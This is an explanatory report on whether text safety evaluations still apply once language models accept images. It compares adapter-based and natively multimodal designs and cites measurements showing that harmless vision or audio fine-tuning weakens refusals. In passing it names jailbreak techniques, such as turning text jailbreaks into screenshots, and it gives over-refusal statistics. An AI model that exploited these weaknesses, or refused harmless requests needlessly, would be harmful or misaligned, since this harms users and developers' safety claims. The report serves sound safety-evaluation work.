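# Reusing text safety evidence for models that accept images: adapter-based and natively multimodal designs

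## How a language model is made to accept images

A multimodal language model accepts inputs besides text, most often images. Many developers build one from a language model they already have. Suppose a company has trained a text model, measured how often it answers harmful requests, paid outside testers to attack it, and checked whether it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The company then attaches a second network that converts pictures into a form the text model can process, and trains the combination on images with captions. It now has to work out which of its results from the text-only system still apply to the product that accepts images.

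Other models learned from several kinds of input from the start, including, according to their developers, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini. Such a model may have no text-only predecessor. Testers may still have typed most of their prompts, though, which leaves the question of how far those results apply when a user adds an image. For both designs, the answer depends on how and when training changed the model's weights.

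### The text model before images

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. Everything after the lookup works on vectors. A stack of layers transforms them, and within each layer an operation called attention lets one position in the sequence use information from other positions. Finally, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

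In pretraining, developers run the model on enormous amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, to improve its predictions of the next token. In safety training, developers then fine-tune the model on a far smaller set of examples and human preferences so that it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. To evaluate the model's safety, testers send it fixed sets of harmful and harmless requests and count the harmful answers and needless refusals. A red team of experts looks for failures that the fixed sets miss, and separate tests measure dangerous capabilities. Text safety evidence consists of the results of all these evaluations that use only text input.

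A language model looks up a vector for each token of text and passes these vectors to its layers. The layers process vectors the same way whether or not they came from the vocabulary. A developer who can turn a picture into vectors of the right length can therefore add them to the sequence at this step, next to the vectors for the words.

### An encoder and a projection layer

LLaVA, an open model from 2023, does this in about the simplest way possible. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced it, starts with a vision encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of vectors. The encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which had already learned, in separate training, to match images with their captions. It cuts the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels (a picture 224 pixels on a side gives 256 squares) and returns a vector for each. These vectors do not fit the language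 model, so a trainable matrix W converts them:

H = W · Z, where Z = g(X)

Here X is the image, g the encoder, Z its output, and H a list of vectors, each the same length as a word embedding. LLaVA feeds H and the user's question to Vicuna, an open chat model. Vicuna is the language backbone, the text-trained model to which the encoder is attached. W is the adapter, the trained part that connects the encoder to Vicuna.

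This design matters for safety tests because the vectors that the encoder and W produce from a picture need not match the embedding of any word. A typed prompt can only supply embeddings from a finite vocabulary.

*Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of tutorial notes, describes LLaVA's training in two stages. The first stage trains only the projection W, on image captioning. The second trains both W and the language model, Vicuna, on instructions and answers about images, so the resulting Vicuna has different weights from the original. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) gives the same account and adds that training the projection alone was enough for a chat demonstration, though it took longer.

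A model's architecture does not determine which weights are trained. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a LLaVA-style model, trained on LLaVA-1.5's data, in which the encoder and the language model stayed frozen throughout and only a linear projection was trained. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey, describes most of LLaVA's language model as frozen even in the later stage, which contradicts both accounts from 2023. A developer cannot tell from "LLaVA-style" on a model card whether the language weights are still the ones that were tested.

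### An encoder and cross-attention layers

In the other common adapter-based design, the image never joins the sequence of tokens. DeepMind's Flamingo is an early example. According to *Flamingo* (2022), a frozen vision encoder turns a picture or video into a grid of features, which can be of any size. A module called the Perceiver Resampler condenses these features into exactly 64 vectors, and cross-attention layers let the text positions draw on them. The language model is also frozen, so only the resampler and the cross-attention layers are trained. Vision training therefore leaves the original language weights unchanged, which matters a good deal for evidence about text.

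Meta took up the design for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an image encoder of 630 million parameters, trained in five passes over 2.5 billion image-text pairs. Additional layers later bring it to 850 million parameters. In the language model, a cross-attention layer follows every fourth self-attention layer. These cross-attention layers form the adapter, and in the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, they add about 100 billion more, which is larger than the complete 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

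Llama 3.2 Vision is the version Meta released, in September 2024, with 11 and 90 billion parameters. Meta, in its model card, says that the model builds on the text-only Llama 3.1 and adds a "separately trained vision adapter", with 6 billion image-text pairs as training data. The card also gives the computing time for each stage. For the smaller model these are:

- 147,000 GPU hours of pretraining on images and text
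- 98,000 hours of "annealing", a second and final pretraining stage
- 896 hours of supervised fine-tuning, on example answers
- 224 hours of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human preferences between answers steer the model

Meta attributes the tuned model's helpfulness and safety to the last two stages, which make up less than half a percent of the total training hours. Hours are a poor measure of effect, since a short fine-tuning run can change behaviour a lot, and safety training is also a very small part of text models' training. The schedule does show that Llama 3.2 Vision had its own fine-tuning and preference training, in addition to whatever its text predecessor had received.

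### Joint pretraining

Natively multimodal models, also called jointly trained models, mix text with images or other inputs in the main pretraining. One example is Chameleon, which Meta published in 2024. *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon, describes an image tokenizer that converts a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, each one of 8,192 possible codes. These codes share a vocabulary of 65,536 entries with the text tokens, and the model learns to predict the next token whether it belongs to a sentence or to a picture. Training used roughly 10 trillion tokens of mixed material. Because vision was not added to a finished text model, there was no text model to test beforehand.

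Qwen3.5, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in February 2026, is a more typical example of a model family called natively multimodal. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement says the model is natively multimodal "via early text-vision fusion", and the Qwen model card describes early fusion training on multimodal tokens. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains that a vision encoder turns the image into a short sequence of visual tokens, which the backbone processes together with the language tokens. LLaVA handles images in much the same way. The main difference is that Qwen3.5's backbone learned from interleaved text, images and video, whereas Vicuna, the backbone of LLaVA, had been trained only on text.

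A native model can also become the starting point for an adapter-style build. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that also handles audio. Its language model starts from Qwen3.5's weights. The developers kept that language model fixed while they trained first the adapters and then the vision and audio encoders. A general training stage of about 4 trillion tokens followed, in which audio had the largest share. The question of reusing safety evidence can therefore come up again here, with Qwen3.5 as the tested predecessor and audio as the new input.

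### Levels of fusion

*FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the difference between adapter-based and natively multimodal designs as a matter of degree. It studies how easily 18 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) are misled by altered images, and sorts the models into three levels.

First-level models, such as LLaVA-1.5, connect a frozen or lightly adapted vision encoder to a language model through a projection, and this bottleneck is the only junction between the two. Second-level models, such as Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, have been trained jointly on images and text at large scale, but the visual tokens enter once, through a connector, and deeper layers receive no fresh visual input. In third-level models, visual information takes part throughout the language computation. Some inject visual features again at several depths, as Qwen3-VL does with a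 technique called DeepStack, while others share their layers between images and text from the first layer on. A fourth-level model would have one backbone, one tokenizer for everything and no separate vision encoder, but none of the open-weight models in the audited sample meets this description.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a model's level varies with its family, size and training data, so trends across levels are correlations. Sorting models into levels is also difficult. They put Qwen3.5 at the third level, but *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing with Structured and Native Multimodal* (2026) reports that it maps visual features into the language space once, without the repeated injection that Qwen3-VL used. On wiring alone, Qwen3.5 seems to fit the second level.

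Gemma 4, Google's open-weight family, is hard to classify for a different reason. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) calls the models natively multimodal, and their pretraining data includes images. But their vision encoders, which have 150 or 550 million parameters depending on the model, stay frozen during pretraining. A frozen encoder is characteristic of the first level, although E4B, the only Gemma 4 model in the audit, is at the third.

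The remark about the fourth level also needs its qualifier, because a Gemma 4 model outside the audit has no vision encoder. In the 12-billion-parameter version, a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters replaces the 550-million-parameter encoder. The model applies it to patches of 48 by 48 pixels, adds their coordinates, and passes the result straight to the backbone. Google says in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* that this lets the backbone "take over visual processing". Gemma 4 12B still doesn't strictly reach the fourth level, because its patches never become tokens from a common vocabulary. Chameleon does convert images into such tokens, but it uses an image tokenizer that its developers trained separately.

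*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) names Gemma 4 12B and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, as the first large open-weight models to handle text, audio and images without a separate encoder. Its thesis is that the language model learns to do the encoder's work itself.

### Two meanings of "native"

Much of the confusion goes away if we ask separately when images entered a model's training and where they enter its network.

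Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, call a model native if its developers trained it from scratch on all kinds of input at once, without a pretrained language model or vision encoder. This definition concerns when the parts are trained, so a native model can use either early fusion, where raw image patches go almost directly into one shared network, or late fusion, where a separate component processes the image first. The researchers trained both kinds. By this definition, Gemma 4's 31-billion-parameter model is not native, because it relies on a pretrained encoder.

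Other writers use the same words differently. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) files LLaVA under "early fusion", on the ground that image and text combine before the decoder starts. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) gives LLaVA as an example of late fusion. Both describe the same wiring. It is safer to ignore the labels and write down the answers to the two questions:

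| Model | When images enter training | Where they enter the network | Vision encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | After the language backbone's pretraining | Input sequence, through a projection | Yes |
| Flamingo | After the language backbone's pretraining | Cross-attention layers | Yes, frozen |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | After the language backbone's pretraining | Cross-attention layers | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 | During pretraining | Input sequence, through a vision encoder | Yes |
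| Gemma 4 31B | During pretraining | Input sequence, through a vision encoder | Yes, frozen in pretraining |
| Gemma 4 12B | During pretraining | Input sequence, as nearly raw patches | No |
| Chameleon | During pretraining | Input sequence, as tokens from the vocabulary | No, but a separate image tokenizer |

Some models fall between the adapter-based and natively multimodal designs. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 1.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text, then continued its pretraining with images added and 70% of the data still text, a stage they call midtraining. A model made this way has a text-only predecessor that someone could have tested, but the long further training may have changed all of its weights.

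Their paper also describes a design that the table leaves out. It adds modules to the first eight layers of the backbone and uses them only for image tokens. In those layers, the model passes each image token through both the shared weights and the modules, then sums the results. For a text token, a switch sets the modules' contribution to zero, so text-only input goes through exactly the same computation as it would without the modules. Answers to text can still change if training also updates the shared weights.

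Researchers disagree about whether a separate encoder is worth having. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models and found that those without an encoder (early fusion) performed about as well as those with one (late fusion), and slightly better at small sizes. Brown and colleagues found that a model without an encoder needs about three times the compute to match one with an encoder on questions about images. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's setup, in which the encoder may have learned too slowly and the measure of success averaged in text performance, hiding the early-fusion models' weakness on images. Their explanation is plausible because they tested the models directly on visual questions. However, neither study went beyond a few billion parameters or measured safety.

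Developers have not settled on one method either, so a model's release date does not indicate how it was given vision. Brown and colleagues list Meta's Muse Glimmer, from 2026, as having a frozen encoder, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as having an encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model. Inkling was released without an encoder, but its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has one with 292 million parameters.

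### What developers of closed models disclose

For the open-weight models above, an outsider can usually answer both questions. For the closed ones this is much harder.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) says that GPT-4 and GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, had the same training process, which ended in 2022. The model was pretrained to predict the next word from "a large dataset of text and image data" and then trained further with RLHF. If this account is accurate, OpenAI did not finish a text model and attach an image encoder afterwards, and the gap between releasing GPT-4 in March 2023 and making image input broadly available that September was a delay in deployment. However, the passage does not describe the architecture or state when in pretraining the images were introduced, so it does not establish that GPT-4V is a native model in Shukor and colleagues' sense.

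OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) makes a stronger claim about that model's successor. It says that GPT-4o was "trained end-to-end across text, vision, and audio" and that one neural network processes all inputs and outputs. In end-to-end training, errors in the final answer can be used to adjust every part of the network, including whichever part first handles the image. This rules out an encoder that stayed frozen throughout, but GPT-4o could still have an encoder, including one that started with weights from earlier training. The card places GPT-4o among the jointly trained models but does not show which of the designs in the table it uses.

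How Gemini accepts images can't be inferred from Gemma, the open model family from the same company. Google DeepMind says that Gemma 4 uses Gemini's tokenizer and undergoes the same safety evaluations as the Gemini models, but neither fact shows whether Gemini has a vision encoder or, if it does, whether that encoder stayed frozen. Models can take in images differently even within one family, as the 12B and 31B Gemma 4 models do, though both appear in the same report.

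## What must hold for text results to apply once images are accepted

Suppose testers send a text model 1,000 harmful requests and it answers 10 of them harmfully, a harmful-response rate of 1%. If the developer then adds image input and wants to keep quoting the 1%, it must rely on two premises. The first, continuity on text, is that the model with vision behaves on text-only input as the tested text model did. The second, transfer to images, is that a safety property found on text input also holds when the input contains an image.

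Neither continuity nor transfer implies the other, so each needs its own evidence. Continuity compares two models on one kind of input, while transfer compares two kinds of input. If the developer leaves the language weights alone, the model may treat typed requests exactly as before and still give a harmful answer when a photograph comes with the request. If the developer instead retrains the whole model on pictures and well-chosen refusals, the new model might refuse 99% of harmful requests about photographs but refuse fewer harmful typed requests than the old model did.

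### The overall failure rate

The failure rate of the product as a whole is a weighted average:

f = (1 − q) · f_text + q · f_image

Here q is the share of inputs that contain an image, f_text is the vision-enabled model's failure rate on text-only inputs, and f_image is its failure rate on inputs with an image. The old text result can stand in for f_text only if continuity holds, and for f_image only if transfer holds. If both hold, f equals the old text result for any value of q.

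The table shows the four possibilities for a text model that tested at 1%, with images in 10% of inputs. All the rates are assumed for illustration.

| Which premise holds | f_text | f_image | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Continuity only | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Transfer only | 3% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 3% | 20% | 4.7% |

If only continuity holds, the true failure rate is nearly three times the one the developer would quote. About two thirds of the failures come from the tenth of inputs that contain an image. More work on text would not help much, since removing every text failure would still leave a rate of 2%.

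A harmful-response rate counts only harmful requests, so q has to be the share of harmful requests that contain an image, which may be very different from the share in ordinary traffic. People who want a harmful answer will send images if images work better, so among them q will rise towards 1 and f will approach 20%. The average is therefore a fair guide to accidental harm, but the worse of the two rates matters more for deliberate misuse.

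### A frozen language backbone

Continuity is easiest to defend when vision training leaves the language backbone frozen. The probabilities that a language model assigns to the next token depend on its weights and its input. If the weights are the same numbers as before, and the adapter does nothing when there is no image, then for any text x and any answer y:

p_new(y | x, no image) = p_old(y | x)

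If a model with vision runs the same computation on text prompts as the original text model, it will behave the same way on them. This is a stronger guarantee than a test could give, because it covers every text prompt, including untested ones. It also means that any jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals) that worked on the text model will work on the model with vision.

Freezing a language model's weights preserves its behaviour on the text inputs already tested, but does not show how it will behave when a user adds an image. The same weights then operate on vectors that the text tests never produced, which enter either in the input sequence or through the cross-attention layers.

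### Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta makes the frozen-weights argument for Llama 3.2 Vision. In the release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta says it updated the image encoder while training the adapter but "intentionally did not update the language-model parameters". Meta concludes that the vision models keep all their text-only capabilities and that developers can use them as a "drop-in replacement" for Llama 3.1.

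The statement covers only adapter training. The announcement also describes several rounds of post-training, with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers) and added safety data, but it does not mention whether the language weights stayed frozen during those rounds. A safety argument depends on this, because even a short fine-tuning run at the end, if it updated the language weights, would mean they no longer matched those of the text model.

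*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which describes Meta's earlier vision experiments with Llama 3, supplies most of the missing detail. During vision pretraining, the adapter was attached to the pretrained language model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. Before supervised fine-tuning, Meta swapped in the weights of the instruction-tuned language model and kept those frozen too, updating only the vision encoder and the adapter. Meta then averaged the weights of the best fine-tuned versions, which left the language weights unchanged because they were identical in every version. For the DPO stage, the paper mentions training only "the vision adapters", which implies but does not state that the language weights stayed frozen. The paper also does not specify which weights Meta updated in a final round of tuning on a small set of high-quality conversations.

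The documents provide good but incomplete support for continuity in Llama 3.2 Vision, and part of that support comes from a paper about its predecessors. Outsiders can also check directly by comparing the shared layers number by number, since Meta has published the weights of both Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 Vision.

The argument also requires the software to skip the cross-attention layers when there is no image. The paper is consistent with this, since it describes text tokens as passing only through the language backbone. A faulty implementation that ran the cross-attention layers on an empty or dummy image could change the answers even if every language weight were unchanged.

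Meta's model card, on NVIDIA's *llama-3.2-90b-vision-instruct* page, lists the vision models' text scores for general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and multilingual problems, but no harmful-response rate for typed requests. If the language weights are the same, Meta had no need to measure that rate again. It would still need to measure the rate for requests with images, which the card also omits. The card does report tests and mitigations for the risk that the models identify people in photographs, which text tests could hardly have covered.

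Supported uses also differ between text alone and text with an image. The model card for Meta's *Llama-3.2-11B-Vision* lists eight supported languages for text, but only English for text with an image. A test of refusals in German still applies to German text without an image. Adding an image to the same request puts it outside the supported uses, although the model doesn't prevent a user from sending it.

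### Phi-4-multimodal

Freezing the backbone can limit image performance. Microsoft, which released the small open model Phi-4-multimodal in 2025, argues that models with added cross-attention layers preserve text performance but do worse on image benchmarks than models with fully fine-tuned language weights. If so, developers have a standing reason to unfreeze the backbone.

Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) presents a compromise. The base is Phi-4-Mini, a text model with 3.8 billion parameters, which stays "entirely frozen". Microsoft adds a vision encoder, a projector and a low-rank module (LoRA) on every linear layer of the language model. Where such a layer has a weight matrix W and an input x, it computes

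y = W · x for text-only input

y = W · x + B · A · x for input with an image

Microsoft trained the matrices A and B on image data. They are much thinner than W, which keeps the vision module at 370 million parameters, about a tenth the size of the base. With the module switched off, the layer is identical to the one in Phi-4-Mini, so the report claims that performance on pure text is unchanged.

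With the module switched on, the model differs more from its text version than Llama 3.2 Vision does. Microsoft describes the switch as depending on the input mode, such as text only or text with an image, so the module apparently acts on the whole input, including the words, whenever an image is present. A harmful request typed under a harmless photo would then go through weights that differ, in effect, from those Microsoft's text red team examined. In the design by Brown and colleagues, by contrast, only image tokens pass through the added modules.

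The language base seems to have stayed frozen through the later training stages. Microsoft trained the vision module, then a separate speech module, and then tuned the vision module again on images with spoken questions. The report describes the base as frozen in this last stage too. Some of the image fine-tuning data concerned safety, and if the base was frozen, what the model learned from that data must be stored in the vision module, the projector or the encoder.

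Identical computation should give the same text safety scores, apart from chance. Yet the two models' scores differ:

| Text-only test | Phi-4-Mini | Phi-4-multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, English | 3.75% | 4% |
| Harmful responses, English, with known jailbreaks | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| Harmful responses, average of eight languages | 3.91% | 5.06% |
| Refusals of harmful prompts | 93.5% | 92% |
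| Refusals of harmless prompts | 20.8% | 26.4% |

The report says the multimodal model "errs a little more on the safety side" with harmless prompts, but it doesn't explain how this happened when the base model was frozen.

Chance may account for some of this. Models with identical probabilities can still give different answers if the software draws each token at random, and in the harmful-response tests GPT-4o played the hostile user, so the two models probably did not receive the same messages. But the multimodal model had the higher harmful-response rate in all eight languages. If the models were the same and the languages independent, one model would have the higher rate in all eight about once in 128 tries. The languages are probably not fully independent, so this suggests a real difference but does not prove one. Other possible causes are a different system prompt, a low-rank module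 that was active when it should have been off, or a slightly different version of the base.

The gaps are mostly small, and Phi-4-multimodal did not become a dangerous model on text. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume from a design diagram alone that text behavior is unchanged. An easy check is to give the original text model and the version that accepts images the same few hundred text prompts and compare the probabilities they assign to each next token. These should match apart from rounding. If they don't, something between prompt and answer has changed, and reusing the old text results needs a new justification.

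The report's results can be used to test transfer for speech but not for images. Microsoft used the same kind of measurement for spoken prompts as for typed ones and found 3.25% harmful responses, against 4% for text. This is the like-for-like comparison that the transfer premise requires. Speech did no worse on this test, but Microsoft had converted its text safety data into speech and trained the model on it. The image tests use a different scale, on which the model scored between 6.39 and 8.91 out of 10 depending on the benchmark. These scores aren't comparable with a percentage of harmful responses, so neither f_image nor its distance from f_text can be calculated from these figures.

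### What breaks the identity in practice

Post-training the whole model is the most obvious way to lose continuity by construction, and LLaVA and many later open models lost it this way. Once the shared weights have changed, even slightly, the equation above no longer holds and the developer has to test the text behaviour again. The next section reports measurements of how much such training reduces refusal behaviour.

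A text result applies to the model together with the system prompt used in testing, because a new system prompt can change behaviour even if the weights stay the same. Developers often rewrite the system prompt when they add image input, if only to tell the model that it can now see pictures. An audio test of Phi-4-multimodal indicates how large the effect can be. Microsoft asked the model to infer sensitive attributes, such as religion or medical conditions, from a speaker's voice. The model did so on 27% of the prompts without a system prompt and on 0.4% with one that addressed the problem. A prompt that pushes the model to be as helpful as possible with pictures might well make it less safe instead.

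Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, changes each weight slightly. Most answers will stay the same, but if testers examined a 16-bit text model and the company ships a 4-bit model with vision, the shipped backbone's weights differ from the tested ones, even if they were frozen during training. Text-only models have the same problem, but adding vision makes it more pressing because the encoder and adapter also need memory, and a developer may quantize the backbone to make room.

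In a conversation, the input can include an image even when the latest message is only text. If a user sends a photograph, gets an answer, and then types a question, the model normally still processes the image's vectors along with the rest of the conversation. This turn counts towards q in the mixture formula, so a product team that counts only messages with an uploaded image will underestimate q. If the software drops the picture after the first answer, the remaining input is all text and the identity holds again. However, the history still contains an answer about a picture, which a test set of single typed requests would not have included.

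Finally, some text results describe a system rather than a model. According to the card on NVIDIA's page, Meta's large-scale safety evaluations covered Llama models combined with filters on prompts and responses. If a developer replaces a text filter with one that accepts images, the system is no longer the one that was evaluated, even if the model's weights are unchanged.

### Continuity by test

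If the weights have changed, or outsiders cannot tell whether they have, the developer can still rerun the text tests and compare the results. OpenAI did this for GPT-4V, and the system card reports that, in internal evaluations, the model's refusals of text content were "equivalent to our base language model". OpenAI lists this among the "transfer benefits" of its earlier safety work, but in this report's terms it is a finding about continuity, since both models were given text.

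OpenAI had good reason to check whether the text results still applied, because it had added image-text examples to post-training to reinforce some refusals. If this training updated weights that also process text, the model's design alone could not show that its behavior on text was unchanged.

The card gives no figures for the comparison and does not state how many prompts OpenAI used, which kinds of request they covered, or how close two rates had to be to count as equivalent. These details matter because failures are rare. If two models each give harmful answers to 10 out of 1,000 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval for each true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The true rates could differ by a factor of two or more and still produce the same test result. An unusual jailbreak might also have become easier without being detected, if the test included no prompts of that kind.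 OpenAI's finding is some evidence of continuity, from a company with access to both models, but it is much weaker than showing that the weights are the same.

OpenAI built separate refusal tests for images instead of assuming that the text result applied to them. It replaced some of the words in its existing prompts with pictures and turned known text jailbreaks into screenshots. In effect, the company relied on a brief comparison for the first premise and did most of its new work on the second.

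### Models with no text-only predecessor

If a natively multimodal model has no earlier text model, testers who use text prompts are testing the final weights, or at least some version of them. Results don't have to carry over from a predecessor, so the remaining question is whether results from text prompts also hold when the same model receives images.

A natively multimodal model does not need the premise that adding image input left text behavior unchanged, but that premise is the easier one to establish. The developer of Llama 3.2 Vision can show that the text half of the formula is unchanged and then concentrate on the image half. With a native model, text tests still provide f_text directly, but they provide f_image only if the model treats a request in a picture much as it treats the same request in words. Joint training might help with this, since the same layers learned from both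 kinds of input from early on, but safety training may not have covered both. A developer could pretrain on images and text together and then teach refusals almost entirely in text.

Continuity is also in question again whenever the developer updates the model. Text results from a March checkpoint do not automatically apply to a version released in June after more training on images. The problem is worse for a model that receives images late in pretraining, like the one Brown and colleagues built, because only new tests can show whether results from its text-only predecessor still apply.

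### How a change challenges a safety case

Engineers in railways, aviation and nuclear power have dealt with evidence about changed systems for decades. They often argue that a system is acceptably safe in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide a safety case into four elements: the safety requirements, the evidence, the argument that links the two, and the context, which includes the assumptions and operating limits within which a claim holds. When a change in the world challenges the requirements, evidence or context, the engineer traces the argument from that point to see which claims depended on it.

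The developer of a text-only chatbot might claim, based on refusal tests, that it answers at most 1% of harmful requests. This claim assumes a context in which users type their requests, though the developer may never have written that down because users had no other option. Image input calls this assumption into question in every design. If vision training also changed the language weights, it calls the evidence into question too, because the tests were run on a different model. The developer needs continuity to keep the evidence and transfer to extend the claim to the new context.

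Freezing the backbone preserves the language weights, but not necessarily the assumptions behind the safety argument. Kelly and McDermid give an example from British trains, where a buzzer warns the driver of a signal passed at danger and the safety case assumes that drivers respond to it. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, and the argument fails even though the buzzer still works as it always did. Similarly, the language weights of Llama 3.2 Vision can be unchanged while an assumption about their input no longer holds. Kelly and McDermid note that such challenges are especially hard to recognise when assumptions are unrecorded, and "text input only" is an easy assumption to leave out.

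Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, likewise warn that assumptions valid in one context may be invalid in another. Different results can also rest on different assumptions. For example, Meta relied partly on Llama 3.1's chemical and biological weapons testing for the vision models, and that reuse depends on images adding little to what a model can do rather than on its refusals carrying over.

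A cautious developer could avoid this analysis by discarding every text result and starting again, but expert red-teaming of a large model is slow and expensive. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic literature review, found that existing methods for tracing a change also tend to mark more of a safety case as affected than really is. The frozen-weights argument can reduce the need for retesting. If the developer can show that the text computation is the same, it can keep the text results for text and use the testers' time on images.

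Kelly and McDermid divide the work of updating a safety case into a damage phase, to find what a change has undermined, and a recovery phase, to repair it. They point out that a recovery action may undermine another part of the case. This is a practical risk for models that accept images. A developer who finds that its frozen-backbone model answers too many harmful requests that include images may decide to fine-tune the whole model on image refusals. That might well fix the problem with images, but it would also change the language weights. The text results, which had carried over because those weights were frozen, would then need testing again.

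## How vision training changes responses to text

When vision training updates the language backbone, as it did in LLaVA, only measurement can show whether the model still responds to text as it did before. In one test, a safety-trained chat model gave harmful answers to about a tenth of harmful text requests before vision training and to more than half afterwards, even though the researchers had filtered harmful material out of the training data.

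### Why harmless training data can weaken refusals

Vision training usually has the same next-token objective as pretraining. For an image v, a question x and a reference answer with tokens y_1 to y_T, the algorithm adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y_t | v, x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

If the training data contain no refusals of harmful requests, the training loss does not depend on whether the model still refuses them. Training can then change the weights that refusals depend on, with no penalty for losing the refusals. The data may also push the model towards compliance, because almost every example pairs a question with a helpful answer. Text-only requests pass through the same layers as requests with images, so the change affects them too.

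Researchers first found this effect in text-only models. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) recounts that fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken refusals, and that the choice of examples matters. He et al. selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations or in their effect on the weights, and found that fine-tuning on them made the model less safe.

Keeping vision training short may not do much to preserve a model's refusals. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) measured how far the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, moved in three language models during ordinary instruction tuning. The direction moved most in the early stages, such as the first pass through the data.

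Fine-tuning on audio can also make a model less safe. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three audio models on harmless recordings raised their harmful-response rates from single digits to as much as 87%. This result is close to a worst case because the researchers selected recordings for their similarity to harmful ones. After the training, the models could still detect harmful requests but refused them less often.

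### LLaMA-2 Chat before and after vision training

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, measured the effect of vision training on LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a Meta chat model that already had safety training. They followed LLaVA-1.5's two-stage recipe, which changes the language model's weights only in the second stage. They used a small two-layer network as the adapter and kept the CLIP encoder frozen. The whole process took about six hours on four GPUs.

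If LLaVA's training data contained harmful material, the model could have learned from it. To rule this out, the researchers checked the questions and answers with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and the pictures with a detector for "not safe for work" images. They removed any example that either one flagged.

They then tested the model on two sets of harmful text requests, SorryBench and the jailbreak-focused WildJailbreak. They also used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether each answer was harmful. To measure over-refusal, they used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

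| Test | LLaMA-2 Chat | After vision training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, SorryBench | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| Harmful responses, text average | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| Harmful responses, average of three image benchmarks | Cannot accept images | 96.2% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 68.0% | 19.6% |
| Accuracy, average of seven ordinary text benchmarks | 51.4% | 51.4% |

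WildJailbreak carries almost nine tenths of the weight in the text average. With equal weights, the average would have risen from about 9% to 42%. On SorryBench alone, the rate rose fourfold. The size of the effect depends on how many of the requests are jailbreaks, but it is large on both benchmarks.

The last row of the table may matter most to developers. The average score on the seven benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, mathematics and several languages, did not change. A developer who reran only these benchmarks after vision training would see no sign of a problem and might conclude that the text safety results still applied.

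The 96.2% rate on images has no earlier figure to compare it with, so it can't show that vision training made the model less safe with images. It is far above the 54.4% rate for text, which is evidence against transferring text safety results to images. However, the image benchmarks contain different requests, so the 42-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of adding an image.

### Which layers changed

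To find where the damage occurred, Lee and colleagues gave harmful questions to the original model and to copies saved during vision training. At each of the 32 layers, they measured the cosine similarity between the original model's vector at the last position of the prompt and each copy's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was close to 1 in the earliest layers and fell to around 0.2 in the deepest. It fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, which Shen Li and colleagues had earlier linked to recognising and refusing malicious requests.

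This comparison is weak evidence by itself. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so differences tend to build up with depth, and layers 6 to 14 weren't the ones that differed most. A better test is to freeze some of the layers during vision training and see whether the model keeps more of its refusals:

| Layers kept frozen | Harmful responses, text | Harmful responses, images | Accuracy on visual questions |
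|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 was the only choice that helped, and it did not reduce visual accuracy. This supports the idea that these layers matter for refusals. But it prevented only about a third of the rise from the original 10.4%, so most of the loss must have another cause. Changes elsewhere in the network can alter the frozen layers' input or how later layers use their output. Freezing nine of the 32 layers therefore does not provide the guarantee that freezing the whole backbone does.

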